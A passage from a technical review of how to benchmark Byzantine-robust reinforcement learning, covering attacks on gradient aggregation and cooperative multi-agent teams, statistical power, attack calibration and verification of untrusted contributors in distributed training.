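A filter may do worse than no filter because it can give attackers more influence. In a plain average, 10 attackers among 30 agents always have a one-third share, but with a filter or a median, their influence depends on where their messages lie. The attack keeps each coordinate within 0.85 standard deviations of the agent's recent average. If honest coordinates followed a bell curve, about 40 per cent of them would fall outside that range. The attackers' messages would then cluster near the middle, where a median takes its value and a distance filter places its centre. A strict filter might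 discard noisy honest gradients and keep the malicious ones.

Using recent averages also removes noise from the attackers' messages, which could help a naive learner. That would fit with averaging's higher return under attack on LunarLander. On Acrobot, early episodes often run to the full 500 steps whatever the agent does, so honest gradients contain little information and even a weakened attack may determine what the policy learns. Zheng and Chen did not test these explanations.

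Some of the difference may come from the set-up. The trimmed mean dropped only the five highest and five lowest values of each coordinate, although there were 10 attackers. Agents also sent gradients to FedPG-BR but parameter changes to the other rules. FedPG-BR and averaging had similar returns on LunarLander without attackers, so it is unlikely that one just learned better, but what the agents sent could still affect how vulnerable each rule was.

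Attacks therefore can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. Sign-flips with a factor of −2.5 stopped averaging from learning on LunarLander and left FedPG-BR almost unharmed, while interference at selected steps had the opposite effect. The type of action also matters. Zheng and Chen's method of selecting steps no longer worked properly on a version of LunarLander with the same physics but continuous engine controls. With FedPG-BR, the median degradation there was −23.12 for one form of the attack and 82.05 for another, and in at least one run of each form the attacked team did better than the clean one.

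The choice of attack can therefore change which method scores higher, as well as by how much. On LunarLander, FedPG-BR would score well above averaging in a benchmark with only sign-flips, but more than 300 points below it in one with only Zheng and Chen's attack.

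## Attacks on cooperating teams after training

Many other benchmarks attack a team only after training, when its policies are fixed. The agents share an environment and need each other to succeed. Researchers corrupt either a member's actions or the observations that members receive. A robust aggregator can't help because there are no gradients to combine, so a defence has to change how the team behaves.

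The harm depends on how much the team relies on the corrupted member. If J(π) is the team's expected return with its trained policies, and J(π₋ᵢ, a) is its return when agent i follows some other policy a, then the degradation is

J(π) − J(π₋ᵢ, a)

A random teammate chooses among its available actions with equal probability. A learned adversarial teammate follows a policy trained to minimize the team's return. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* that finding this policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because the other members' policies are fixed and therefore part of the attacker's environment. Random play is one of the policies available to the attacker, so the best possible attack does at least as much harm as a random teammate, although an attack found by actual training may do less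 harm than that.

Below, an ordinary team is one trained without any defence, and a robust team is one trained to cope with disturbances. Degradation and separation mean the same as before, though many of these studies report the percentage of games won instead of the return.

### When a random teammate is enough

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) ran one of the earliest direct comparisons in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of StarCraft II battles in which a separate agent controls each unit and sees only its surroundings. On the map 2s3z, two Stalkers and three Zealots fight an identical force controlled by the computer. The team had learned with QMIX, an algorithm in which each agent's network scores that agent's possible actions and another network combines the scores into an estimate for the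 whole team.

Lin and colleagues took control of one Stalker and played 500 games with each attack:

| What the Stalker does | Average return | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its trained policy | 20.00 | 99.80% |
| Acts at random | 11.10 | 3.40% |
| Takes the action its own network scores lowest | 10.52 | 1.00% |
| Follows a learned adversarial policy | 9.39 | 0% |

Random actions caused 84 per cent of the loss in return that the learned policy caused. Lin and colleagues did not test a robust team, but a random teammate would have been enough to distinguish a good one from the ordinary team. A robust team that won half its games under either attack would have led the ordinary team by 47 percentage points with a random teammate and by 50 with a learned adversary.

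The replays suggest why the attacks did similar damage. The Stalker that took its lowest-scored actions walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed there. The learned adversary also hid until its team was almost beaten, then walked towards the enemy to be killed. Both attacks left four units to fight five. A Stalker acting at random probably helps its team little more than an absent one.

### A few bad steps on six maps

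Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, limited the interference to four or eight steps per game, depending on the map. They compared three attacks:

- The random attack picks the steps, agents and actions at random.
- EGA uses a varied collection of learned attackers, each of which targets one agent at a time.
- Wolfpack forces one agent to take a harmful action, then does the same for three steps to the agents most likely to come to its aid. A prediction model chooses moments when this should do the most damage.

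Their robust method, WALL, trains a QMIX team while the Wolfpack attack is going on. The table gives the percentage of games won, averaged over five training runs:

| Map | Units on each side | Ordinary team: random / EGA / Wolfpack | WALL: random / EGA / Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 | 69.6 / 66.5 / 31.0 | 87.4 / 87.0 / 90.8 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 3 | 91.4 / 72.4 / 84.4 | 99.8 / 98.7 / 99.8 |
| 2s3z | 5 | 80.4 / 54.0 / 39.8 | 94.6 / 88.6 / 92.2 |
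| 8m | 8 | 69.0 / 71.2 / 11.4 | 95.8 / 95.8 / 83.6 |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 94.8 / 83.0 / 59.2 | 98.6 / 97.0 / 98.8 |
| MMM | 10 | 66.4 / 70.6 / 10.4 | 99.4 / 94.2 / 95.0 |
| Mean | | 78.6 / 69.6 / 39.4 | 95.9 / 93.6 / 93.4 |

Without an attack, both teams won at least 97 per cent of their games on every map, so almost all of the separation between them comes from the attacks. It averaged 17 percentage points under the random attack, 24 under EGA and 54 under Wolfpack.

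On 2s3z, the ordinary team still won 80.4 per cent of its games under random interference, compared with 3.4 per cent in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. The two experiments used separately trained teams, and Lin and colleagues always corrupted a Stalker, but the most obvious difference is that their Stalker acted at random for the whole game. On this map, the duration of the interference seems to have mattered more than whether it was optimised.

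The results partly resemble the contrast between CartPole and LunarLander in corrupted training. Random interference lowered the ordinary team's performance by only 4 points on 1c3s5z and 8 on 3s_vs_3z, but by 18 to 33 on the other four maps. A benchmark that used only 1c3s5z would need a stronger attack than random interference, which produced a separation of 4 points there, compared with 40 under Wolfpack.

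However, it is hard to predict which maps are "easy" in this sense. The ordinary team won nearly every clean game on all six maps, so its clean win rate doesn't predict the harm. Team size doesn't predict it either, since the maps with nine and ten units gave opposite results. The number of attacked steps can't explain the difference between 8m and 1c3s5z, because the team on 8m lost far more games after half as many attacked steps.

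The comparison between attacks also needs care, because Lee and colleagues gave every attack the same number of steps, but Wolfpack can corrupt several agents in one step. On MMM it corrupts up to 26 actions per game, compared with 8 for an attack on one agent at a time. On 3m, where it targets only one agent per step, it still cut the win rate to 31.0 per cent, so its strength doesn't come only from corrupting more actions. Wolfpack also did less harm on 8m and MMM when Lee and colleagues chose its steps and follow-up targets at random.

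A learned attack isn't always stronger than a random one. On 8m and MMM, the ordinary team did slightly better under EGA than under random interference, though the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. Lee and colleagues trained the attackers on separate random seeds so that teams would face unfamiliar attacks. The attackers had therefore not trained against the team they met.

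The ranking of the robust methods also depended on the attack. Teams trained against random interference won 89.4 per cent of games under that attack, slightly more than the 87.8 per cent for ROMANCE, a method that trains teams against EGA. Under EGA, ROMANCE won 87.5 per cent and the teams trained against random interference won 76.9 per cent. RARL, which trains a team alongside a single adversary, did no better than the ordinary team under random interference (78.0 against 78.6 per cent) but beat it by 13 percentage points under Wolfpack.

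### What spare team members do

Both sides have the same number of units on all six of these maps, so the team has no obvious spare members. Redundancy means that a team can succeed even if some members fail. An invented example shows its effect. Suppose a team has five members, and each does its part 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. These are the team's chances of success:

| Members who must do their part | All five sound | One does its part half the time | One never does its part |
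|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 92% | 80% | 66% |
| 3 | 99% | 97% | 95% |

A task separates ordinary and robust teams best when the team can still succeed after one member fails, but only if the others change what they do. If the task needs all five members, even an unreliable one does great damage, and no defence can help against one that always fails. If it needs only three, even a member that always fails causes a loss of about 4 points, so a defence can recover very little.

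Li, Guo and colleagues built their StarCraft test on this principle. They added a fourth marine to one side of a three-against-three battle and let an attacker control one of the four. The hostile marine cannot shoot its own side, so three honest marines still face three enemies. In their second task, in which agents collect food on a grid, the honest majority can likewise complete the task alone.

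The robust method, EIR-MAPPO, gives each agent a network that uses what the agent has observed to estimate which teammates are hostile. The agent's policy takes this estimate into account. With a learned adversarial teammate, the robust team came close to the highest return possible under attack on both tasks, 20 in StarCraft and 1.0 in the food task.

The other methods did much worse, even though their teams had just as many uncompromised members. In one StarCraft game, with a team trained using MADDPG, an ordinary algorithm, the hostile marine walked away from the fight and two others followed it, leaving the last marine to face three enemies. The marines had learned to cooperate by responding to one another's movements, which gave the attacker a way to harm the team.

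Li, Guo and colleagues also tested random teammates, noisy observations and adversaries trained against other algorithms. Averaged over all the disturbances, EIR-MAPPO's return was 25.45 per cent higher than that of the other methods in StarCraft and 5.88 per cent higher in the food task. Some of those other methods are also designed to be robust, so these figures don't measure the gap between EIR-MAPPO and an ordinary team.

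In the third task, a random teammate cannot separate any two methods. Two agents each choose between two actions in each of 100 rounds. In one state they score by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different ones. If one agent chooses at random, the pair scores half the time whatever its partner does. With one point per success, every method then has an expected return of 50. A learned adversary can separate methods by up to 50 points, because it can exploit a partner with predictable habits and push the return towards 0, while a partner that chooses at random still gets 50.

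A team with more units than it needs can still lose when one of them is attacked. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) attacked one marine in a team of eleven fighting eleven enemies. The QMIX team won only sometimes under this attack, even though teams trained with ten marines beat eleven enemies almost every time on a standard map. A team trained with eleven marines may come to depend on all of them.

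Extra runs could separate the reasons a team does worse when one member turns adversarial. The performance gap between the full team and a team trained with one unit fewer measures the value of the unit. If a member of the full team stands idle after training, any further loss comes from the team's learned reliance on that member. Any additional loss when the member is adversarial comes from active sabotage.

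### Noise in the agents' observations

An attacker can also change what an agent sees without changing its policy. Lin and colleagues altered the Stalker's inputs to make it take the actions selected by an adversarial policy. This lowered the team's return by 10.62 points, almost exactly as much as controlling the Stalker directly. The attack required access to the Stalker's network.

In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) studied attackers who know much less. They used 22 environments: ten versions of a food-collecting task, six robot warehouses and six StarCraft battles. Each attack could change each number in an agent's observation by at most ε. Most teams had learned with MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for cooperative tasks.

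Their random baseline is unusually demanding because they tried five kinds of noise and reported whichever did the most harm at each value of ε. Earlier studies mostly used uniform or normal noise, which is weaker than the shared limit suggests. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square size of only 0.58ε, and normal noise with standard deviation ε, clipped at ±ε, reaches 0.72ε. Noise that is always either −ε or +ε has a root-mean-square size of ε. An optimised attack of that size could beat uniform noise just by being larger.

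Andam and colleagues compared this baseline with two new attacks. Misalign needs access to the agents' observations but not their actions. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of the others, then looks for small changes to the observations that make the predictions as wrong as possible, so that the agents' observations no longer describe the same situation. Hadamard adds a fixed-size pattern to each agent's observation without reading any data. The patterns for different agents are orthogonal (at right angles to each other).

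In the food and warehouse tasks, Hadamard consistently did more harm than the best random noise. Its advantage was less clear on three StarCraft maps, 10m_vs_11m, 27m_vs_30m and protoss_5_vs_5, possibly because random patterns are already nearly orthogonal when observations contain many numbers. The cosine of the angle between two random patterns of ±ε is typically about 1/√d, where d is the length of the observation. This is 0.26 in the smaller food tasks, where d is 15, and 0.06 on 27m_vs_30m, where d is 285. Observation length can't be the whole explanation, because some warehouse observations are even longer and Hadamard still beat random noise there.

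The food tasks also give the cleanest evidence that harm grows with the need for coordination. In the highly cooperative versions, agents can collect food only if all of them act on it at the same moment, while the grid and the number of agents stay the same. Returns fell faster under attack in these versions. The next table shows how much longer episodes became under the Misalign attack with ε = 0.2:

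| Grid and what agents can see | Standard rule | All agents must act together |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8, whole grid | +52% | +104% |
| 8×8, two squares around them | +32% | +139% |
| 10×10, whole grid | +12% | +23% |
| 10×10, two squares around them | +14% | +66% |

The pattern is less regular at some other values of ε. With ε = 0.75, episodes on the fully visible 8×8 grid became 286 per cent longer under the standard rule and 227 per cent longer under the cooperative one. The cooperative episodes had probably reached their time limit, because their increase was exactly the same at ε = 0.5.

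The attacker's choice of agents also matters. When only some agents could be attacked, Andam and colleagues used Misalign's network to find those whose observations were easiest to predict from the others', and added Hadamard patterns to those observations. On one cooperative food task, choosing two of the three agents this way lowered the return by up to 58 percentage points more than choosing them at random. The average extra drop was 11.5 points in the food tasks and about 6 in the other two groups of tasks. Andam and colleagues tested no robust teams, so their study does not show whether the attack separates robust teams from naive ones.

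### Mild and severe disturbances

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks: six with pairs of robotic hands, six with groups of small drones, three in traffic control and three in regulating power-grid voltage. The teams learned with MADDPG, MAPPO or HAPPO, a related algorithm to MAPPO for teams whose members differ.

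Li, Mao and colleagues tested 13 kinds of disturbance. Twelve alter the observations or actions of either one agent or all of them, and are random, chosen to do the most harm at the current step, or learned to do the most harm over the whole episode. The thirteenth changes the environment, for example by making obstacles larger. For each disturbance, they measured robustness (the return while it lasts) and resilience (the return after it stops, when the team continues from the state it has reached).

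Under mild disturbances, teams with higher clean returns also tended to have higher returns under attack. This correlation weakened almost linearly as the damage grew (r = 0.85). Returns under a weak attack therefore mostly reflect how well a team performs without one.

Random and learned disturbances are not always comparable in this study. Li, Mao and colleagues write that disturbances to one agent's actions replace its policy 20 per cent of the time, but according to their appendix, the learned attacker controls the agent all the time. A learned attacker could therefore do more harm partly because it acts five times as often as random disturbances do.

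Robustness to one disturbance also did not reliably predict robustness to another. MADDPG teams coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO teams coped better with disturbed observations. Li, Mao and colleagues call disturbances to observations, actions and the environment "uncorrelated", but their test shows only that correlations were weaker between these groups than within them. They found a similar difference between attacks on one agent and attacks on the whole team.

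Training settings also had large effects. In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single setting mattered more than switching algorithms. On average, choosing the best settings for each task raised clean returns by 52.60 per cent, robustness by 34.78 per cent and resilience by 60.34 per cent, without adding any defence. The same settings raised the robustness of ERNIE, a method that trains agents to act consistently when their observations change slightly, by 65.83 per cent. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because one of the recommended settings saves whichever version of a team scores best on clean return, robustness and resilience combined. Still, a team trained with a defence and good settings could outscore an ordinary team with poor settings even if the defence contributed nothing.

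## How benchmark design decides whether an advantage can appear

Before the first run, researchers choose a task, a training budget, a number of attackers, settings for the naive learner and an attack. Any of these choices can hide a real advantage or create a misleading one.

### Ceilings and floors

If returns on a task cannot exceed a cap, then

separation ≤ cap − naive return under attack

When a naive team scores close to the maximum under attack, a comparison can show how much harm a defence does but very little of its benefit. CartPole's maximum score is 500, so a naive team that still averages 498 under attack leaves a robust method at most 2 points to gain. In Zheng and Chen's experiments, averaging lost a mean of 1.63 points on CartPole without an ensemble and 3.00 with one. If the clean teams scored 500, no defence could have beaten averaging by more than those amounts, although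 a bad defence could have lost to it by hundreds of points.

One remedy is to test the trained policies on longer episodes, without changing training. Another is to count how many episodes each team needs before its return stays above a threshold such as 475.

Scores can also get stuck below the maximum. In *RoAd-RL*, a PPO agent on a simulated motorway kept 1.000 times its clean score under all three attacks, with each of six defences and with none. A policy that takes the same action whatever it observes would produce this pattern. Attacks on observations can't hurt such an agent, so its scores don't measure how well the defences work.

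A floor on returns can hide differences between teams that fail. Acrobot returns cannot fall below −500, so a team with a clean return of −100 can lose at most 400 points. Without an ensemble, averaging and two of the robust rules lost between 285 and 351 points there. Runs that fail completely all score −500, however bad their policies are, which may make these rules look more alike than they are. LunarLander returns can fall much further below zero, but a 250-point gap between teams scoring −150 and −400 would have no practical value if both crash every time.

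A learner that never mastered the task also has little performance to lose under attack. In *RoAd-RL*, the weak PPO agent, with no defence, scored 28 to 47 per cent higher on LunarLander when attacked than when not attacked. The paper warns against interpreting this as robustness, since small disturbances can help a poor policy by accident.

### Training budget and learning speed

Suppose that two attacked teams start CartPole with a return of 20 and improve at a steady rate. The robust team reaches 500 after 1,000 episodes per agent and the naive team after 3,000. The separation then depends on when training stops:

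| Episodes per agent | Robust return | Naive return | Separation at the end | Separation averaged over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 260 | 100 | 160 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 320 | 160 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 340 | 160 | 200 |
| 3,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 160 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 96 |

If training stops after 1,000 episodes, the naive team appears unable to learn the task, but after 3,000 its final return doesn't show that it learned three times as slowly. Learning speed matters most when episodes are hard to collect, as with real robots. If people will use the finished policy for a long time, final return matters most. Averaging return over training reflects both, but the measured gap still shrinks as the budget grows because the teams perform equally well in the later episodes.

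The learning curves of Jordan and colleagues let readers compare the teams at any budget, but counting episodes per agent favours teams over lone learners. A team of 13 that needs 1,000 episodes per agent plays 13,000 in total. A lone learner that needs 5,000 episodes is slower by this measure, even though it uses far less experience.

Some researchers report the best score a method reached at any point in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) shows how misleading this can be on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games that allows two to three hours of play per game. CURL was evaluated using maximum scores and appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above the published CURL results.

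Maximum scores are especially risky under attack because attacks can make performance unstable. If a team's test scores fluctuate around a constant mean with a standard deviation of 60, the best of 20 independent tests will be about 112 points above that mean. For a steadier team with a standard deviation of 20, the best will be about 37 points above the mean. The scoring method alone therefore gives the unstable team an advantage of about 75 points.

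### The number of attackers and the effort spent on the naive learner

Jordan and colleagues used 3 attackers among 13 agents because this is the largest number their theorem covers. This is a sensible default because it puts the naive learner under as much pressure as possible while the robust learner's guarantee still holds. In small teams, however, one attacker more or less can change the result completely. For example, under a sign-flip attack with a factor of −2.5 on ten agents whose honest gradients all equal g, the average is 0.65g with one attacker, 0.30g with two, −0.05g with three and −0.40g with four. A benchmark with two attackers might therefore make averaging look safe, even though a third would reverse the average's direction.

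A benchmark should test several corruption fractions, including one above the limit set by the robust method's theorem. If the robust learner still does well above that limit, the limit is probably too conservative for the attack used.

The naive learner's settings need as much care as the robust learner's. If a researcher spends weeks tuning a new method but copies the baseline's settings from an old paper, the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning effort. In experiments by Li, Mao and colleagues on cooperating teams, better training settings raised robustness by about 35 per cent on average without any defence. Both learners should get the same number of tuning trials, on seeds and attacks that do not appear in the final comparison.

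Including a very simple defence also helps. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) studied federated supervised learning, in which many devices jointly train a model on labelled data, and found that norm bounding protected the model about as well as rules that need much more computation. In norm bounding, the server shrinks every message longer than a fixed limit to that limit, then takes the plain average.

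In the example with three attackers among ten agents, a limit equal to the length of g would shrink each false message from −2.5g to −g. The average would rise from −0.05g to 0.40g, which points in the same direction as g. If a robust method beats plain averaging but not norm bounding, its whole advantage may come from limiting message length. Choosing the limit could be harder in reinforcement learning because honest gradients can grow much larger as the policy improves.

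### How many runs a comparison needs

Training the same method twice can give quite different returns. Suppose that the standard deviation between runs, σ, is 60 points for both methods. With n runs of each, the standard error of the difference between their means is

60 · √(2/n)

For 10 runs this is about 27 points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 53 points either side of the observed separation. The power of a comparison is its chance of detecting a real difference, here by producing an interval that excludes zero. To detect a true gap δ with 80 per cent power, each method needs about

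n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ²

runs. A gap of 20 points takes about 141 runs per method. With only 10 runs, the chance of detecting it is about 11 per cent, and the true gap would have to be about 75 points for the chance to reach 80 per cent.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per method for a gap of 20 | Gap of 50 | Gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | 6 | 2 |
| 60 | 141 | 23 | 6 |
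| 120 | 565 | 90 | 23 |

The smallest of these numbers are slightly too low, because the formula treats σ as known. Researchers have to estimate it, and the variation among clean runs is a poor estimate of the variation among attacked runs. On LunarLander with an ensemble, Zheng and Chen's clean FedPG-BR teams scored 228.6, 211.9 and 245.4, a standard deviation of 17. Under attack they scored 80.5, 74.4 and −125.2, a standard deviation of 117. To detect a degradation of 50 points, a researcher would calculate that 2 runs were enough using the clean standard deviation alone, but that 44 were needed using both.

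One way to gain precision with less compute than training more teams is to test each policy on more episodes. The expert LunarLander policy in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* had a standard deviation of 73.8 points between episodes, so an average over 10 test episodes has a standard error of about 23 points. If the 60-point spread between runs includes that noise, testing on 100 episodes would reduce the number of runs needed to detect a 20-point gap from 141 to about 122.

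Another option is to give both methods the same seeds and starting policies, as Fan and colleagues did, and analyse the difference within each pair. A correlation of 0.5 between the paired returns halves the number of runs needed. But the correlation may be close to zero, because the two methods soon play different episodes even from the same start. Agarwal and colleagues add that a fixed set of seeds may favour one algorithm, and that results should hold for new seeds.

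Most papers on reinforcement learning use 3 to 10 runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k and found that reliable comparisons of median scores needed 50 to 100 runs. Since few groups can do that many, they recommend reporting intervals instead of single numbers and publishing the result of every run. They usually compute the intervals with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs many times to estimate how much the summary score varies. The bootstrap works reasonably well from about 10 runs when researchers pool many tasks, but with 3 runs the intervals are too narrow. On a single task, it is less useful with few runs. Benchmarks of Byzantine agents typically have only two or three tasks, so they benefit much less from pooling than Atari 100k, which has 26 games.

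The confidence interval should be for the difference between the two methods. With 10 runs and a standard deviation of 60, each method's interval is about ±37 points, so the intervals of two methods 60 points apart overlap. Yet the interval for their difference runs from about 7 to 113, which excludes zero. Jordan and colleagues shade one standard deviation around each curve, which is even wider. Overlapping bands in such a plot are weak evidence that two methods perform equally.

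Finding no significant difference is also weak evidence of equality. If the same experiment had observed a separation of zero, the interval of compatible values would still run from −53 to +53 points. To conclude that an attack doesn't separate two methods, a researcher should choose the largest gap that wouldn't matter, perhaps 20 points, and check that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero.

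Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarising runs by the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This reduces the influence of outliers, but under attack the outliers may be the failures that a defence should prevent. If 16 of 20 attacked runs reach 500 and 4 collapse to 20, the mean is 404, but the interquartile mean is 500, the same as if all 20 had reached 500. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above each possible score, which would show the 20 per cent of runs that failed.

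### Choosing an attack without choosing the result

Jordan and colleagues write that on simple tasks "a stronger adversary is needed" to show their method's advantage. A sceptic could object that anyone who chooses an attack because it separates two methods has decided the result in advance.

The objection to choosing the attack that best separates the methods is partly statistical. Suppose two methods are equally good and a researcher tries five attacks on them, with 10 runs per method under each attack and a standard deviation of 60 points. On average, the largest of the five observed differences will favour the robust method by 31 points. The chance that at least one difference looks significantly positive is 12 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for a single attack chosen in advance. Using only new runs with the chosen attack for the final comparison would remove this bias.

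New runs do not help if the attack really does suit one method. *RoAd-RL* has a small example from LunarLander, where a DQN agent defended itself by averaging its last three observations. The scores are fractions of the undefended agent's clean score, averaged over several attack strengths:

| Attack on the observations | No defence | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one large step | 0.793 | 0.805 |
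| PGD, ten smaller steps | 0.848 | 0.871 |
| JSMA, changes to a few features | 0.920 | 0.885 |

The defence helped slightly against the two more harmful attacks but made things worse against the mildest. It would therefore look harmful in a benchmark that used only JSMA and useful in one that used only PGD. In the 2026 LunarLander results, averaging beat every robust rule, which is a far larger reversal of the same kind.

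Researchers can still look for strong attacks fairly. They should set each attack's strength by how much it harms the naive learner, before running the robust learner, and include an attack designed to hurt the robust learner. They should also report the attacks that made no difference, as Jordan and colleagues did with random actions on CartPole.

Fixing the rules in advance helps, but leaves some freedom. Zheng and Chen kept the same attack settings for every task and registered the thresholds for their additional defences beforehand. A defence passed only if its median and largest degradation were both below 49.7 points and its clean return was at least 90 per cent of normal. On CartPole, however, they tried two versions of the attack, both fixed in advance. FedPG-BR in an ensemble lost 164.9, 0 and 0 points when different groups of attackers favoured different actions, and 139.5, 0 and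 192.4 points when all the attackers favoured the same action. They report both versions, but their main table contains only the second, whose mean loss is twice as high.

### A calibration procedure

These precautions can be combined into one procedure, which uses the lone learner as a reference point:

1. Train lone learners and clean teams, and confirm that the naive team beats the lone learner. If it doesn't, choose another task or a larger team, because cooperation has no benefit to protect.
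2. Attack the naive team with increasing strength until its return falls below the lone learner's. At that point an honest agent would do better to leave the team.
3. Run the robust team against the same attacks at the same strengths, using new seeds for both teams.
4. Add an attack designed with knowledge of the robust method, and run it on both teams.
5. Report every strength, including those with no separation.

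The scaling factor determines the strength of a sign-flip attack, and the variance determines the strength of a large-noise attack. For a random-action attack, benchmark designers can vary the number of attackers or the share of their actions that are random.

In an invented example on a task like LunarLander, 3 of the 13 agents are attackers. Each setting has 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 60 points between runs, so the 95 per cent interval for a difference is about ±30 points. A lone learner scores 120, the clean naive team 220 and the clean robust team 210. Cooperation therefore adds about 100 points, and any loss from protection is too small to measure.

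| Attack | Naive return | Robust return | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip, factor −1 | 215 | 208 | −7 |
| Sign-flip, factor −2 | 190 | 205 | +15 |
| Sign-flip, factor −3 | 105 | 195 | +90 |
| Sign-flip, factor −4 | −60 | 200 | +260 |
| Attack designed against the robust rule | 200 | 60 | −140 |

The naive team falls below the lone learner somewhere between factors of −2 and −3. Testing only a factor of −1 would therefore show no benefit from protection, while testing only −4 would show a very large one. The robust team scores 5 points higher at −4 than at −3, perhaps because longer false messages are easier to spot, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

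Under the attack designed against the robust rule, the robust team scores below both the naive team and the lone learner, so an honest agent that expected this attack should work alone. If the attacker knows which method the team uses and can choose any of these five attacks, the naive team's worst return is −60 and the robust team's is 60, which gives the robust method a worst-case advantage of 120 points. If the attackers can only manage a factor no stronger than −2, there is no clear reason to prefer the robust method.

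The table and its three reference settings require 13 sets of 30 runs, or 390 in total. If each run took 15 hours, the upper limit for Jordan and colleagues' LunarLander experiments, 50 four-core machines would need just under five days. A group with fewer machines could use a few runs to find the attack strength at which the naive team fails, then use most of its compute budget on strengths above and below that point.

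### What a shared library can standardise

When every group writes its own attacks, results for attacks with the same name may not be comparable. *RoAd-RL* is a software library of shared attacks, defences and measures for reinforcement learning. Researchers can combine any attack with any defence without rewriting either. The library derives the seed of every test episode from a published formula and tests a range of attack strengths by default, which makes it harder to report only a convenient strength. Its first benchmark covers 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, with 600 test episodes for each.

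Those 600 episodes come from six trained agents, one for each pairing of three algorithms with two families of tasks, and the three seeds per setting vary only the test. The results are therefore precise about these agents, but they don't show whether another DQN agent trained the same way would be equally vulnerable.

The scoring method can also cause problems. *RoAd-RL* divides the area under the curve of return against attack strength by the corresponding value for the clean, undefended agent. When the clean return is close to zero, this division inflates the scores. A defence that clips unusual observations gave the weak PPO agent scores below −16 on LunarLander. As a hypothetical example, if the clean return were 12, a drop to −199 would be enough to produce such a score. Agarwal and colleagues use a safer scale for games, which sets random play at 0 and a fixed reference player at 1.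 Combining results from all attack strengths into one number also hides the strength at which a defence begins to help.

The library's attacks change what a trained agent observes and don't corrupt messages during training, so a study of Byzantine agents would still need its own versions of random actions, large noise and sign-flips. *RoAd-RL* leaves multi-agent tasks to future work, along with attacks that lack access to the policy's internals. Until a shared library covers these cases, papers need to state the details that determine an attack's strength, such as the variance of the noise and the baseline subtracted from returns.

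### Whether the attackers are realistic

Even a well-calibrated attack may be impossible to carry out. Shejwalkar and colleagues make this objection to research on federated learning, where attacks often assume that an adversary controls a quarter of the participants. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, that would mean controlling 250 million phones.

They tested plain averaging with much smaller corrupted fractions. The table gives the accuracy of the shared model in per cent:

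| Data | No attack | False data from 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that averaging is highly robust in practice. That seems fair for false data, but losing 9 or 10 points when one device in 10,000 is malicious is hardly negligible. Existing robust rules lost less than 1 point in most settings, even when 1 per cent of devices were malicious. Robust rules could therefore be separated from averaging at realistic fractions of malicious devices, although simple defences such as norm bounding were enough to show the difference.

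Reinforcement-learning benchmarks with 10 to 30 agents are closer to what Shejwalkar and colleagues call the cross-silo case, in which up to a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, train a model together. They found that false data did no harm in this case, even with plain averaging. They consider false updates unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. The random-action attack resembles false data because the agent computes a correct gradient from bad episodes. But this attack stopped teams that used plain averaging from learning on LunarLander, so the result from supervised learning does not always hold in reinforcement learning.

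A high fraction of corrupted agents is easier to justify for accidents than for attacks. A bad software update could disable a third of a robot fleet, but it would not make those robots calculate the messages that exactly cancel everyone else's. A benchmark meant to represent faults should therefore combine high fractions with crude errors such as random actions, and one meant to represent sabotage should combine low fractions with well-informed attackers. Testing against many attackers with complete knowledge is still useful for finding a method's limits, as long as the paper doesn't present the result as a forecast.

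Some systems with untrusted participants avoid averaging false gradients. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter language model on computers that volunteers contributed over the internet. The volunteers' machines generate answers to mathematics and programming problems, and trusted machines calculate all the updates. Contributors send no gradients, so large noise, sign-flips and the cancelling attack are impossible in their usual form.

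The closest equivalent of a random-action attacker is a machine that submits answers from the wrong model. To detect this, each machine must supply a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which a trusted validator recomputes up to 100 times faster than the machine generated the answers. The system also assigns problems by a fixed formula, so contributors can't pick easy ones. If a submission fails a check, the system penalises the contributor and removes it from the pool.

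Validators can save time by checking a random sample. If they checked 10 per cent of files, a contributor that submitted 20 bad ones would have a 12 per cent chance of escaping detection. Some false reports may also be harder to catch. One check requires reported rewards to lie within set bounds, so by itself it would not detect a wrong answer submitted with the reward for a correct one.

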